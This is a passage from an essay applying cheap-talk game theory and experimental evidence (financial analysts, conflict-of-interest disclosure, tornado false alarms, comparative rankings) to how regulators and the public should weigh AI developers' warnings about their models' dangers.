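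Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, showed that in many cases both the expert and the receiver are better off when the receiver can learn about the expert's bias only through cheap talk than when a rule forces the expert to disclose it. Hiding the bias lets the more biased type communicate more precisely, and the less biased type may gain too if the two types lean in opposite directions. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (November 2026) finds a related benefit even when the sender's motives are known.

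### When disclosure helps

Disclosure is more attractive when some developers are aligned and the rest are extreme. In the earlier example with a 25% chance of alarmism, the receiver's expected loss is 0.037 without disclosure. If developers had to reveal their type, the aligned ones could report every state exactly, and the receiver would ignore the alarmists, whose claims were already uninformative. The expected loss would fall to 0.021.

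Disclosing bias also tends to help when developers can withhold evidence but not fake it. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, model an expert that may or may not know the state. A receiver who knows the expert's bias is more suspicious of its silence, so the expert reveals more evidence. But some silent experts know nothing, and a suspicious receiver overreacts to their silence. In the model, disclosing the bias hurts the receiver only if the bias is fairly small and the expert is unlikely to be informed. An AI developer that has tested its own model is probably well informed, which favors disclosure wherever its claims rest on evidence that others can check.

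A developer can't prove which way it leans just by announcing its motives. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) study a sender with either a high or a low bias that can describe its bias before it learns the state. With one sender, there is no equilibrium in which both types report their bias truthfully and the later advice is useful. The highly biased sender gains by posing as the mildly biased one, and any reward large enough to stop it would tempt the mildly biased sender to lie instead. Two senders competing for the receiver's business can reveal their biases truthfully under some conditions. To disclose its motives credibly, a single developer needs evidence beyond its own statement, such as published contracts or shareholdings.

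Whether to reveal a developer's interests therefore depends on what the receiver suspects. If the receiver suspects that some developers would warn of danger regardless of the evidence, revealing their interests separates them from the others. If developers have moderate interests that pull in different directions, revealing those interests may leave the receiver with less information. Both conclusions assume that receivers correctly discount warnings for bias, which real listeners may not do.

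### How investors discount analysts

Financial analysts are a good test because their motives are familiar and companies later publish the earnings the analysts tried to predict. Analysts tend toward optimism. Company managers may shut out an analyst who criticizes them, and an analyst's employer may hope to win the company's banking business.

Blanes i Vidal compared 1,178,425 forecasts of quarterly earnings, most of them from the 1990s, with the consensus of other analysts at the time. For a $40 share, actual earnings averaged only 1.3 cents above the consensus when an analyst forecast 10 cents above it, but 13.6 cents below when an analyst forecast 10 cents below. Investors seem to have known this, since the share price rose by 0.15% on the day of the higher forecast but fell by 0.7% on the day of the lower one.

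The reaction also depended on the analyst's record, although share prices may fall more on bad news than they rise on good news, whoever delivers it. Blanes i Vidal sorted analysts by how often their past forecasts had turned out too high. Among the fifth with the least optimistic records, a forecast of 10 cents above the consensus raised the price by 0.27%. Among the fifth with the most optimistic records, it raised the price by 0.02%, and the earnings that followed were actually lower. Bad news moved prices by about the same amount whatever the analyst's record. The theory predicts this pattern, since suspicion of optimism gives no reason to doubt a pessimistic forecast. But earnings fell by more than the pessimistic forecasts indicated, whereas Blanes i Vidal's model implies that investors can take those forecasts literally.

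If listeners treated AI developers the same way, they would give very little weight to another warning from a developer with a long record of warnings, but would take its reassurances almost at face value.

Share prices mostly reflect the people who trade the most money. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, separated large investors from small ones by treating trades above $50,000 as institutional and trades below $20,000 as individual. They measured whether buyers or sellers initiated more trades than usual on the day of an analyst's recommendation and the day after. Fewer than 5% of the 121,130 recommendations in the sample advised selling.

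| Recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No significant reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No significant reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sell | Sell |

Large investors behaved as if they had moved every recommendation down by one grade, while small investors took the recommendations literally. Some analysts were affiliated, meaning that their banks had recently helped the recommended company sell shares, which gave them a stronger motive to praise it. Large investors gave these analysts' positive recommendations less weight than those of other analysts, while small investors treated both kinds of analyst alike. Over the following year, a portfolio that followed unaffiliated analysts literally trailed the market by 4.5%, and one that followed affiliated analysts trailed it by 17.8%.

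Small investors may not have known which analysts had such ties, since finding out takes time. But that can't explain why they trusted buy recommendations in general, because anyone who followed analysts could see that they almost never said "sell". Malmendier and Shanthikumar also found that small investors didn't respond more to analysts whose firms never did this kind of banking business, although that independence was easy to check. A regulator with expert staff may discount an AI developer's warnings about as well as the large investors discounted analysts' recommendations, but people who see the same warnings in the news have much less practice at it.

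### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest remedies naive trust. The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. In each of six rounds, advisers closely examined a jar of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. For half of this second group, a notice in bold type directly under the suggestion disclosed the conflict. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

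| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

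Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice than they did without disclosure, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Their errors grew and their pay fell by about a fifth, though the fall in pay was borderline statistically significant. In theory, estimators should have ignored advisers whose incentives were disclosed, because those advisers gained from a high guess and never lost by it.

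Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarizes later experiments that support both explanations but favor the second. Participants judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict. The evidence for deliberate offsetting was mixed, because some advisers toned down their advice after disclosure for fear of losing all credibility.

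In the coin-jar experiment, people tended to underestimate how much the jars held, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. To address this flaw, Cain repeated the test with 261 participants and four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same estimator for all four houses. Advisers without a conflict suggested prices averaging about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed it $255,000. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

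These results resemble Li and Madarasz's but have a different cause. In their theory, disclosure does harm because a biased sender cannot communicate credibly with a receiver who discounts correctly. In the experiments, disclosure did harm because advisers exaggerated more and estimators discounted too little.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. One die was worth more than twice as much as the other on average, but some advisers won a prize only if the chooser picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse die without disclosing their interest, 52% of choosers complied. When they disclosed it, 81% did. The choosers trusted the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing because a refusal would imply that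 the adviser was corrupt. The effect weakened when choosers decided in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. Members of the public usually hear an AI company's warning at a distance and learn of its motives from journalists or rivals, so this pressure probably affects them little. It could have more effect on an official who works with the company's staff every week.

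Some experiments find that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

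In one of the experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people gave biased advice less weight only when it was clearly biased, came with a disclosure, and arrived at the same time as advice labeled as unbiased. People who received a single piece of advice from a conflicted adviser took it nearly at face value, whether or not the adviser disclosed the conflict. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gives readers a second opinion of this kind, but a reader who sees only the company's own document has nothing to compare it with.

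## What is lost when no warning is believed

Estimators in the coin-jar experiment trusted conflicted advisers too much. Listeners can also do the opposite and treat every warning from an interested party as uninformative. Cheap-talk theory explains when this is the right response and why the habit can persist where it does harm.

### Why babbling is always possible

In a babbling equilibrium, the sender chooses among its messages with the same probabilities in every state, and the receiver takes the best action given its prior belief alone. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. If a regulator responds in the same way to every statement a developer makes, no statement gets the developer a better result than any other, so the developer loses nothing by choosing its words without regard to the danger. Words chosen that way have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they leave the regulator's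 belief at its prior, and the regulator is right to respond to them all in the same way. If the developer says something that no developer would say in this equilibrium, Bayes's rule does not determine what the regulator should believe, and the regulator may keep its prior.

Communication can fail even when the sender is unbiased. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) describes a sender and a receiver with identical interests. The state is high or low with equal probability, and both players earn 2 if the receiver's action matches it and nothing otherwise. Suppose the sender tells the truth half the time and says the opposite the other half, while the receiver believes the message half the time and assumes the opposite the other half. Each then earns 1 on average, and neither can do better by changing alone, although both would earn 2 if the sender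 always told the truth and the receiver always believed it.

In the basic cheap-talk model, a developer whose warnings are ignored gains nothing by being either accurate or inaccurate. In practice, finding out how dangerous an AI model is takes money and staff time, and a developer whose reports change nothing can save both by reissuing last year's text. Even a small cost of accuracy therefore gives it a reason to babble, which means issuing warnings that don't depend on the actual danger.

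Some developers may report honestly whether or not anyone listens. Their messages remain informative, so a receiver who ignores them may be making an avoidable mistake. Disbelieving every warning can therefore be an error at first and become correct later, once the honest developers stop reporting honestly.

### How theorists choose among equilibria

Economists usually rule out implausible equilibria by restricting what a receiver may conclude from a message no sender is expected to send. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) explain in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* that this fails for cheap talk because babbling senders can use every available message at random, which leaves no unexpected message to interpret.

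In 1993 Joseph Farrell proposed a stronger test, called neologism-proofness. It assumes that the sender can always say something new, such as "my model's danger is below 0.2", and that the receiver should believe the statement if the senders it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. An equilibrium fails the test if any such statement exists.

For example, a developer with a bias of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 danger scale might face a regulator who ignores its claims and always responds at 0.5. If the regulator believed the claim "below 0.2", it would respond at 0.1. A developer at exactly 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is indifferent between the two. The claim would therefore benefit every developer below 0.2 and hurt every developer above it, so babbling fails the test.

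The best equilibrium, which has its cut at 0.3 and a response of 0.65 to the high message, also fails Farrell's test. If the regulator believed the new claim "above 0.63", it would respond at about 0.82, and exactly the developers above 0.63 would gain. Chen and colleagues point out that whenever this standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model has more than one equilibrium, none of them passes the test.

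Their own test, "no incentive to separate", is less demanding. An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state does at least as well as it would by proving that state. With a bias of 0.1, a developer with a harmless model wants a response of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, which is 0.4 too strong, while proving its model harmless would give it 0, which is only 0.1 too weak, so babbling fails. The two-message equilibrium passes because it gives the developer 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is. In the standard model, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes.

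Chen and colleagues justify this test by adding a little honesty to the game. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small, independent chance that the receiver believes whatever it hears. In another, lying carries a slight penalty. As these additions shrink toward zero, the game's equilibria approach ones that pass the test, provided that the sender never gives a more dangerous model a milder report. The version with a penalty also requires that the receiver never respond more weakly to a stronger report. Wolitzky notes that it is unclear how much the added honesty or these ordering conditions would achieve alone.

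*Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) examines whether an equilibrium survives small disturbances when each side keeps adjusting to what the other did last. With a bias of 0.1, suppose that developers below 0.02 begin to send a distinct reassuring message. The regulator learns to respond to that message with 0.01 and to everything else with 0.51. Developers up to 0.16 now prefer the reassuring message. After the regulator adjusts again, this cutoff moves to 0.23, then to about 0.27, and keeps rising toward 0.30, its value in the best equilibrium. With a bias of 0.3, the same process destroys communication. A cutoff that starts at 0.30 falls to 0.10 and then to 0, so the reassuring message disappears.

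Gordon, Kartik and colleagues reach a similar result for messages with a shared order, such as grades from 1 to 10, when neither side reverses that order. In the standard model, repeated adjustment leads to the most informative equilibrium, and a sender biased toward alarm eventually uses only the highest messages. With ten grades, a developer with a bias of 0.1 would use only 9 and 10, and a regulator would learn to treat a 9 as reassuring.

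These results show how a moderately biased developer and its audience can escape babbling, starting with statements that go against the developer's bias, such as reassurance from a developer that leans toward alarm. A true alarmist has no such escape, because babbling is then the only equilibrium, and it passes Chen and colleagues' test. The adjustment process also needs a regulator that acts on the first few believable statements, so it cannot start if the regulator has stopped reading them.

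### The price of disbelief

How much a receiver loses by ignoring every warning depends on who is speaking and what is at stake. In the earlier example, 50% of developers were honest, 30% were alarmists and 20% were minimisers, with a loss of 1 from taking precautions and 3 from unguarded danger. The expected loss per model was 0.52 if the receiver heeded warnings and 0.60 if the receiver ignored them. Ignoring warnings therefore added 0.08 to the expected loss, a fifth of the amount that perfect information would have saved.

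For every 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, a regulator that heeds these warnings takes 40 precautions, 16 of them against dangerous models. It also loses 12 on the other 4 dangerous models, because their developers are minimisers and give no warning. Now suppose that only 35% of developers are honest and 45% are alarmists. A warning still raises the probability of danger from 20% to 31%, but this is below the one-in-three threshold for precaution. Heeding every warning would guard against the same 16 dangerous models but would also require 36 needless precautions, for a total loss of 64. The regulator does better to ignore the warnings, even though they are informative.

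Honest developers' reaction to being ignored can turn the first situation into something like the second. If one in five of them starts attaching the same warning to every model, honest developers and alarmists each make up 40% of the total. Heeding warnings then results in a loss of 60, the same as ignoring them. If any more honest developers do this, the regulator is right to disbelieve warnings.

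A warning too weak to justify precautions can still help a regulator decide which models to inspect. Suppose the regulator in the 35% case can pay 0.5 to inspect a model and learn whether it is dangerous. Inspecting all 100 models would cost 50, and precautions for the dangerous ones would add 20, for a total of 70. Doing nothing would cost 60. If the regulator inspects only the 52 models that come with warnings, it pays 26 for inspections and 16 for precautions, and loses 12 on the dangerous models it misses, for a total of 54.

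### When caution is the default

If the loss is 30 instead of 3, precautions are worth taking when the probability of danger is above one in thirty. A regulator that starts at 20% and believes nothing it is told therefore takes precautions with every model, at a cost of 1 each, and only reassurance can change that decision.

In the original mixture, silence lowers the probability of danger to 7%, which is still too high for the regulator to skip the precaution. Of the 100 models, 60 draw no warning, and 4 of those are dangerous. Skipping the precaution for all 60 would save 60 but lose 120 on the dangerous ones. If minimisers made up only 5% of developers and honest ones 65%, 57 models would draw no warning and one of those would be dangerous. The regulator could then skip the precaution for those 57 and reduce its loss from 1 per model to 0.73.

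| Loss from an unguarded dangerous model | Honest / alarmist / minimiser | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence | Loss per model if the regulator acts only on warnings | Loss per model if it ignores all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 40% | 7% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 35 / 45 / 20 | 31% | 8% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 40% | 7% | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 65 / 30 / 5 | 44% | 2% | 0.73 | 1.00 |

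When the potential loss is 3, it is alarmists who can make developers' messages useless, but when it is 30, minimisers reduce the messages' usefulness more than alarmists do. If 30% of developers are alarmists, reassurance is worth acting on only if fewer than about 10% are minimisers.

Dismissing developers' warnings as marketing therefore doesn't justify doing nothing. A regulator that believes no warnings must decide based on its prior estimate of the danger and the stakes, which may justify precautions with every model. With a loss of 30, a skeptic who puts the chance of danger at 1% would take no precautions, but because of that low prior rather than the developers' lack of credibility.

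### How one exaggeration discredits others

A regulator that can't tell developers apart must judge every warning by the behavior of the whole group. Suppose that of ten developers, five are honest, three are alarmist and two are minimisers. If one honest developer starts to warn about everything, the probability of danger after a warning falls from 40% to 33%, whoever issues it. Because 33% is the threshold for precaution, the regulator no longer gains anything by heeding warnings, including those from the four developers that are still honest.

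Developers in such a group share their credibility. One that exaggerates gets the whole benefit of any extra alarm, while all ten are believed less. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) explains why the damage can last. When outsiders see each member's past behavior only imperfectly, they judge members partly by the group's record. Members of a distrusted group therefore have less to gain from behaving well, and newcomers may inherit a bad reputation from members who have already left.

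AI developers are few and well known, so a specialist regulator can probably judge each by its own record. Members of the public may not distinguish between them if they hear only that "AI companies" have issued another warning. Altman's accusation that Anthropic uses fear as marketing could therefore make the public doubt OpenAI's warnings too.

### Evidence from false alarms

Weather services offer the best field evidence on how people respond to warnings that often prove wrong. Frequent false alarms don't imply dishonesty, because a lower threshold for warning misses fewer dangers but produces more false alarms (Ugarov et al., 2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*).

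Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States where different shares of warnings had been false, controlling for other influences. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They estimate that a fall in the national false-alarm share over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. Longer advance notice and fewer false alarms had effects of about the same size, so the weather service could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes.

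Casualties are only indirect evidence that people ignored warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. In counties where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms over the previous three years, fewer people had taken protective action. Their estimates imply that a rise of 10 percentage points in that share reduced the odds of taking any action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing by about 39%.

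People seemed unaware of how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false. A person's rating did not predict whether that person acted, which makes it harder to explain the result simply as people counting false alarms and losing trust. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect how people respond. Only 11% of the people Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part, and the researchers urge caution about the result. They also note that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

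Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms on trust. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), students decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%. One group got advice to salt at that threshold, and another got advice to salt whenever the chance was at least 10%. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms in the first group and 38 of 56 in the second. The second group trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often.

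The false-alarm rates were close, at 64% and 68%, but the overcautious advice also barely varied, recommending salt on 56 of 60 nights, including all 18 freezing ones. Its likelihood ratio was only about 1.1, compared with about 1.3 for the other group's advice. Students who disregarded the overcautious advice may have lost trust in it, or they may have noticed that it gave them almost no information. Making the advice slightly more selective than the 20% threshold had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality, but adding the probability of frost improved both.

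Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found that false alarms make people less likely to follow some kinds of advice than others. In their main study, 240 students played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. The loss occurred half the time on average. Protection cost some students 25 tokens, so their sensible default was to buy it. It cost others 75, so their default was to go without. After forecasts had proved wrong, students became less likely to follow advice to depart from the default, but no less likely to follow advice to stick to it. Students who could buy protection for 25 tokens therefore became less likely to act on advice that they could safely go without it. This fits the case with a loss of 30, in which a regulator that stops listening keeps taking precautions.

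Bolton and Katok also found that false alarms did more damage when the advice came without a probability. Students followed advice to depart from the default 62% of the time when protection was expensive and 68% when it was cheap. Students who saw only the probability of a loss departed from it 88% and 94% of the time. An AI developer might keep more credibility by announcing a 10% chance of serious harm than by calling a model dangerous. But the students saw true probabilities, whereas a biased developer can exaggerate a probability as easily as a verbal warning.

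Weather services have no conflict of interest comparable to an AI developer's. They don't sell storm shelters or compete with the towns they warn, so people can attribute a false alarm to the difficulty of forecasting. Even so, 35% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning issued without good reason, and a few spoke of being lied to. Listeners who know that a developer may profit from alarm have more reason to suspect its motives.

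False alarms about AI are also harder to recognize than false tornado warnings, which can be checked by whether a tornado touched down in the warned area. If a developer calls a model dangerous, restricts access to it, and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe or the restrictions may have worked. Skeptics can count the episode as another false alarm while supporters count it as a success, so the two groups may draw opposite lessons about whether to believe the next warning.

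## Comparisons that a one-sided sender can make credibly

An alarmist can't credibly report a single overall level of danger, because it would send its most alarming message about every model. But a developer usually knows about several dangers, such as how much its model could help hackers and how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, and even an alarmist can sometimes credibly say which is greater.

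### Why a ranking can be honest

Suppose a model's cyber risk and biological risk are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A receiver who hears nothing estimates both at 0.5. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, and the smaller is 1/3. If the developer says that cyber risk is greater, a receiver who believes this raises its cyber estimate to 2/3 and lowers its biological estimate to 1/3. If the developer says that biological risk is greater, the estimates are reversed. In both cases they add up to 1, as they did before the developer spoke.

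A developer that cares only about the sum therefore has no reason to lie, and honest ranking is an equilibrium. The numbers come from *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010), in which the sender is a news network that wants two political scandals to look serious. Such rankings are called comparative cheap talk, and they are credible because the sender can't raise alarm about one thing without lowering it about another.

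A ranking can be quite informative. If a cyber risk above 0.5 counts as serious, the developer names cyber as the larger risk for 75% of models with a serious cyber risk and 25% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 3. The receiver's expected loss, summed over the two risks, falls from 0.167 to 0.111. But the ranking gives no information about the total risk, so it can help a regulator decide where to send inspectors but not how many to hire.

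The developer can also credibly report the exact gap between the two risks. If it says that cyber risk is higher by 0.4, the receiver's estimates become 0.7 and 0.3, which again add up to 1. Reporting the gap cuts the expected loss to 0.083, half the loss without any message. The remaining loss comes from not knowing the overall level of risk, which the alarmist can't credibly reveal.

This alarmist is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A developer that wants a response only somewhat above the truth, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, strictly prefers honesty. If it has quadratic losses and the same bias on both risks, naming the greater risk instead of the smaller one raises its payoff by two thirds of the gap between them, whatever the size of the bias. A developer with a bias of 0.3 can therefore rank two risks credibly, even though it can't say anything credible about one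 risk alone.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, show that a ranking becomes more informative as the number of independent risks grows, much as class rank is more informative about a student in a large class. The expected loss per risk falls from 0.056 with two risks to 0.015 with ten. The receiver can translate a rank into a level only if it knows how such risks are usually distributed.

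### Unequal gains, hidden motives and linked risks

Suppose a developer that sells security software gains four times as much from alarm about hacking as from alarm about biology. If the receiver believed a plain ranking of the two, ranking hacking first would be worth 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3 to the developer and ranking biology first only 2, so it would always rank hacking first.

A receiver who knows these weights can still learn something. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some informative comparison exists for any known weights, as long as the sender's preferences don't depend on the facts. Here the developer names biology whenever biological risk exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times cyber risk, and the receiver then estimates cyber risk at 0.44 and biological risk at 0.74. When the developer names cyber, the receiver estimates cyber risk at 0.56 and biological risk at 0.26. Both messages give the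 developer a payoff of 2.5.

Naming cyber barely raises the receiver's estimate of cyber risk. The receiver learns mainly about biological risk, which the developer is less eager to exaggerate. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.026 on biological risk, but only to 0.080 on cyber risk.

Hidden motives are a more serious problem. A developer that gains 1.03 from each unit of alarm about cyber risk and 1 from each unit about biological risk is no longer indifferent between them, so it always names cyber risk. If the receiver knows only the range in which these gains lie, almost every possible developer has a favorite message and sends it whatever the facts are. Barton (2025) proves in *Robust Communication* that a sender that doesn't care about the facts can't persuade the receiver if its preferences are even slightly private.

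Chakraborty and Harbaugh identify two exceptions. Comparisons still carry information if the sender has fewer possible motives than there are risks to compare. They can also carry information if the receiver is nearly certain of the sender's motive.

A slight reluctance to lie also keeps the ranking truthful for the developer with weights of 1.03 and 1, which gains only 0.01 by naming the wrong risk. The developer with weights of 4 and 1 would gain 1, a hundred times as much. Barton finds that slight sympathy for the receiver or a slight dislike of lying can restore some equilibria but not others, and that sympathy sometimes makes communication harder. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) studies games with two states in which the receiver knows the sender's preferences. It finds that the sender's best payoff from cheap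 talk survives when those preferences depend slightly on the truth.

Dangers from AI may also rise together as models become more capable. Suppose that cyber and biological risks are identical in half of models and independent in the rest. If the developer picks at random when the two risks are equal, naming cyber moves the estimates only to 0.58 for cyber and 0.42 for biological risk. The ranking is still credible, but it leaves out the general capability that drives both risks.

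Correlation can also make one answer more alarming overall. If cyber risk tends to be the greater one in the most capable models, naming cyber as the greater risk raises the receiver's estimate of the total, so an alarmist will always name it. The receiver has to allow for this, as it does for unequal weights. Chakraborty and Harbaugh report a result by Levy and Razin that large biases can rule out informative talk when the issues are both correlated and asymmetric. In their later paper, Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply that the gain from lying shrinks toward zero as such biases grow, so even a tiny penalty for lying can preserve the comparison.

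### Openly one-sided motives

In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) find that when a sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is, and its listeners know this, the sender gains credibility by making the message it would most like to send less informative.

In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gains 2 if the second reform passes, 1 if the first passes and 0 if neither does. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always say that the second reform was the good one.

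In the think tank's best equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. This recommendation is right exactly 75% of the time, and the lawmaker, who is indifferent, follows it half the time. A recommendation of the first reform is always right and the lawmaker always follows it. Either recommendation gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1, compared with 0 for staying silent.

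The lawmaker also benefits from the think tank's advice. In Steg and colleagues' version of the example, the lawmaker gets 4 from a good reform, 0 from a bad one and 3 from changing nothing. The advice raises the lawmaker's average payoff from 3 to 3.33, while full honesty would raise it to 4. If there were only one reform to recommend, neither side would gain from talking.

A comparison can also help an alarmist developer get a regulator to act. Suppose the regulator estimates the risk of two uses of a model at 0.5 each and restricts any use whose estimated risk is above 0.6. It restricts neither use at first, but an honest ranking raises its estimate for the riskier use above 0.6, so it restricts that one. The developer gains equally whichever use is restricted, so it still has no reason to lie. If the regulator instead withdraws a model only when both estimates are at least 0.5, a ranking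 prevents the withdrawal by lowering one estimate below 0.5, and an alarmist would rather not rank the uses.

A sender with one-sided motives can sometimes be informative even on a single scale. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns a fee on every trade and so wants the client to buy or sell as much as possible. The broker can credibly say whether the client should hold more or less than the middle amount, because either answer leads to a trade of the same size. A commentator who profits from any surprising verdict about AI, whether alarming or reassuring, may be in a similar position.

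### An experiment on biased recommendations

In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested these ideas on 80 undergraduates at Indiana University in 2011. Half played consultants and half clients. In each round, one of two projects, A or B, was good, and only the consultant knew which. The consultant recommended one. The client then chose A, B or an alternative whose value, a random amount from $0 to $10, only the client could see. A good project usually paid the client $10 and a bad one nothing. The consultant earned money only if the client chose A or B.

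Each client met each consultant once in every condition. The conditions always came in the order below, and the results are from the second half of each condition. A false recommendation of A means recommending A when B was good.

| Condition | False recommendations of A | False recommendations of B | Clients who followed A / B | Likelihood ratio of A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant earns $8 for either | 11% | 10% | 81% / 76% | 8 / 9 |
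| Consultant earns $10 for A, $5 for B | 41% | 13% | 45% / 77% | 2.1 / 4.5 |
| Clients don't know which of these two pay schemes applies | 56% if biased, 13% if not | 19% if biased, 51% if not | 52% / 72% | about 2 / about 2 |
| Equal pay, but a good B is worth only $5 to the client | 62% | 3% | 58% / 45% | 1.6 / 13 |

With equal pay, clients took the recommended project 79% of the time, whereas in theory they would have taken either project only half the time without advice. When A paid the consultant twice as much, clients became suspicious of recommendations for A but not of those for B. In theory, consultants with no reluctance to lie would have recommended A every time. The actual consultants recommended A in only 41% of the cases where B was good, so their reluctance to lie kept the advice informative.

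Hiding the consultants' pay made even unbiased ones less honest. They recommended B in about half of the cases where A was good, apparently because clients distrusted recommendations for A. There was no clear sign that clients allowed for this. These results support openness about motives, unlike those of the coin-jar experiment, in which disclosing a conflict of interest led to more exaggeration. But consultants had already had practice lying in favor of A when the hidden-pay condition began, which may explain part of the increase in lying among biased consultants.

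In the last condition, consultants had no financial reason to prefer one project over the other, but they tended to recommend the one that clients already valued more. Chung and Harbaugh call this pandering.

Clients earned $27.42 on average over the four conditions. They could have earned about $25 by ignoring the advice and choosing a project only when the alternative was worth less than $5. The advice was therefore worth having, whereas Cai and Wang's receivers would have done better to ignore the messages. The experiment had only four sessions, which Chung and Harbaugh treat as four observations, but the predicted differences in lying appeared in all of them.

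### Reading a developer's rankings

If a developer says that its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology, a regulator should first ask what the developer sells. If the developer profits equally from alarm about either, the ranking is a reasonable guide to priorities. If it sells security tools, the regulator should give that ranking less weight and the opposite ranking more. In the experiment, a recommendation against the consultant's financial interest had about twice the likelihood ratio of one that served it. The regulator should also consider which dangers it is known to worry about, since a developer may name whichever danger is more likely to prompt action.

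The same reasoning applies when a developer ranks its own models. If danger implies power and the developer earns most from its newest model, buyers and regulators should expect it to call that model its most dangerous yet. They would learn more if it named an older or cheaper model as more dangerous in some respect.

A developer may want one model to look dangerous and another to look safe, for instance if it is withholding the first and selling the second. It would then always say that the first is more dangerous, so that ranking carries no information. It can, however, credibly report the models' combined danger. Suppose their danger levels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the developer gains equally from alarm about the first model and reassurance about the second. If it says that the two levels add up to more than 1, the receiver estimates both at 2/3. If it says that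 they add up to less, the receiver estimates both at 1/3. The two estimates are equal in either case, so the developer gains nothing by lying. Its warning about the model it withholds is therefore credible when it also applies to the model it sells.

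## Costly actions as signals

A developer that can't credibly say how dangerous its model is overall may be able to show the danger by giving something up, such as several months of sales. How strongly the sacrifice supports the warning depends on how much a developer whose warning was false would lose by making the same sacrifice.

### Why a large cost is not enough

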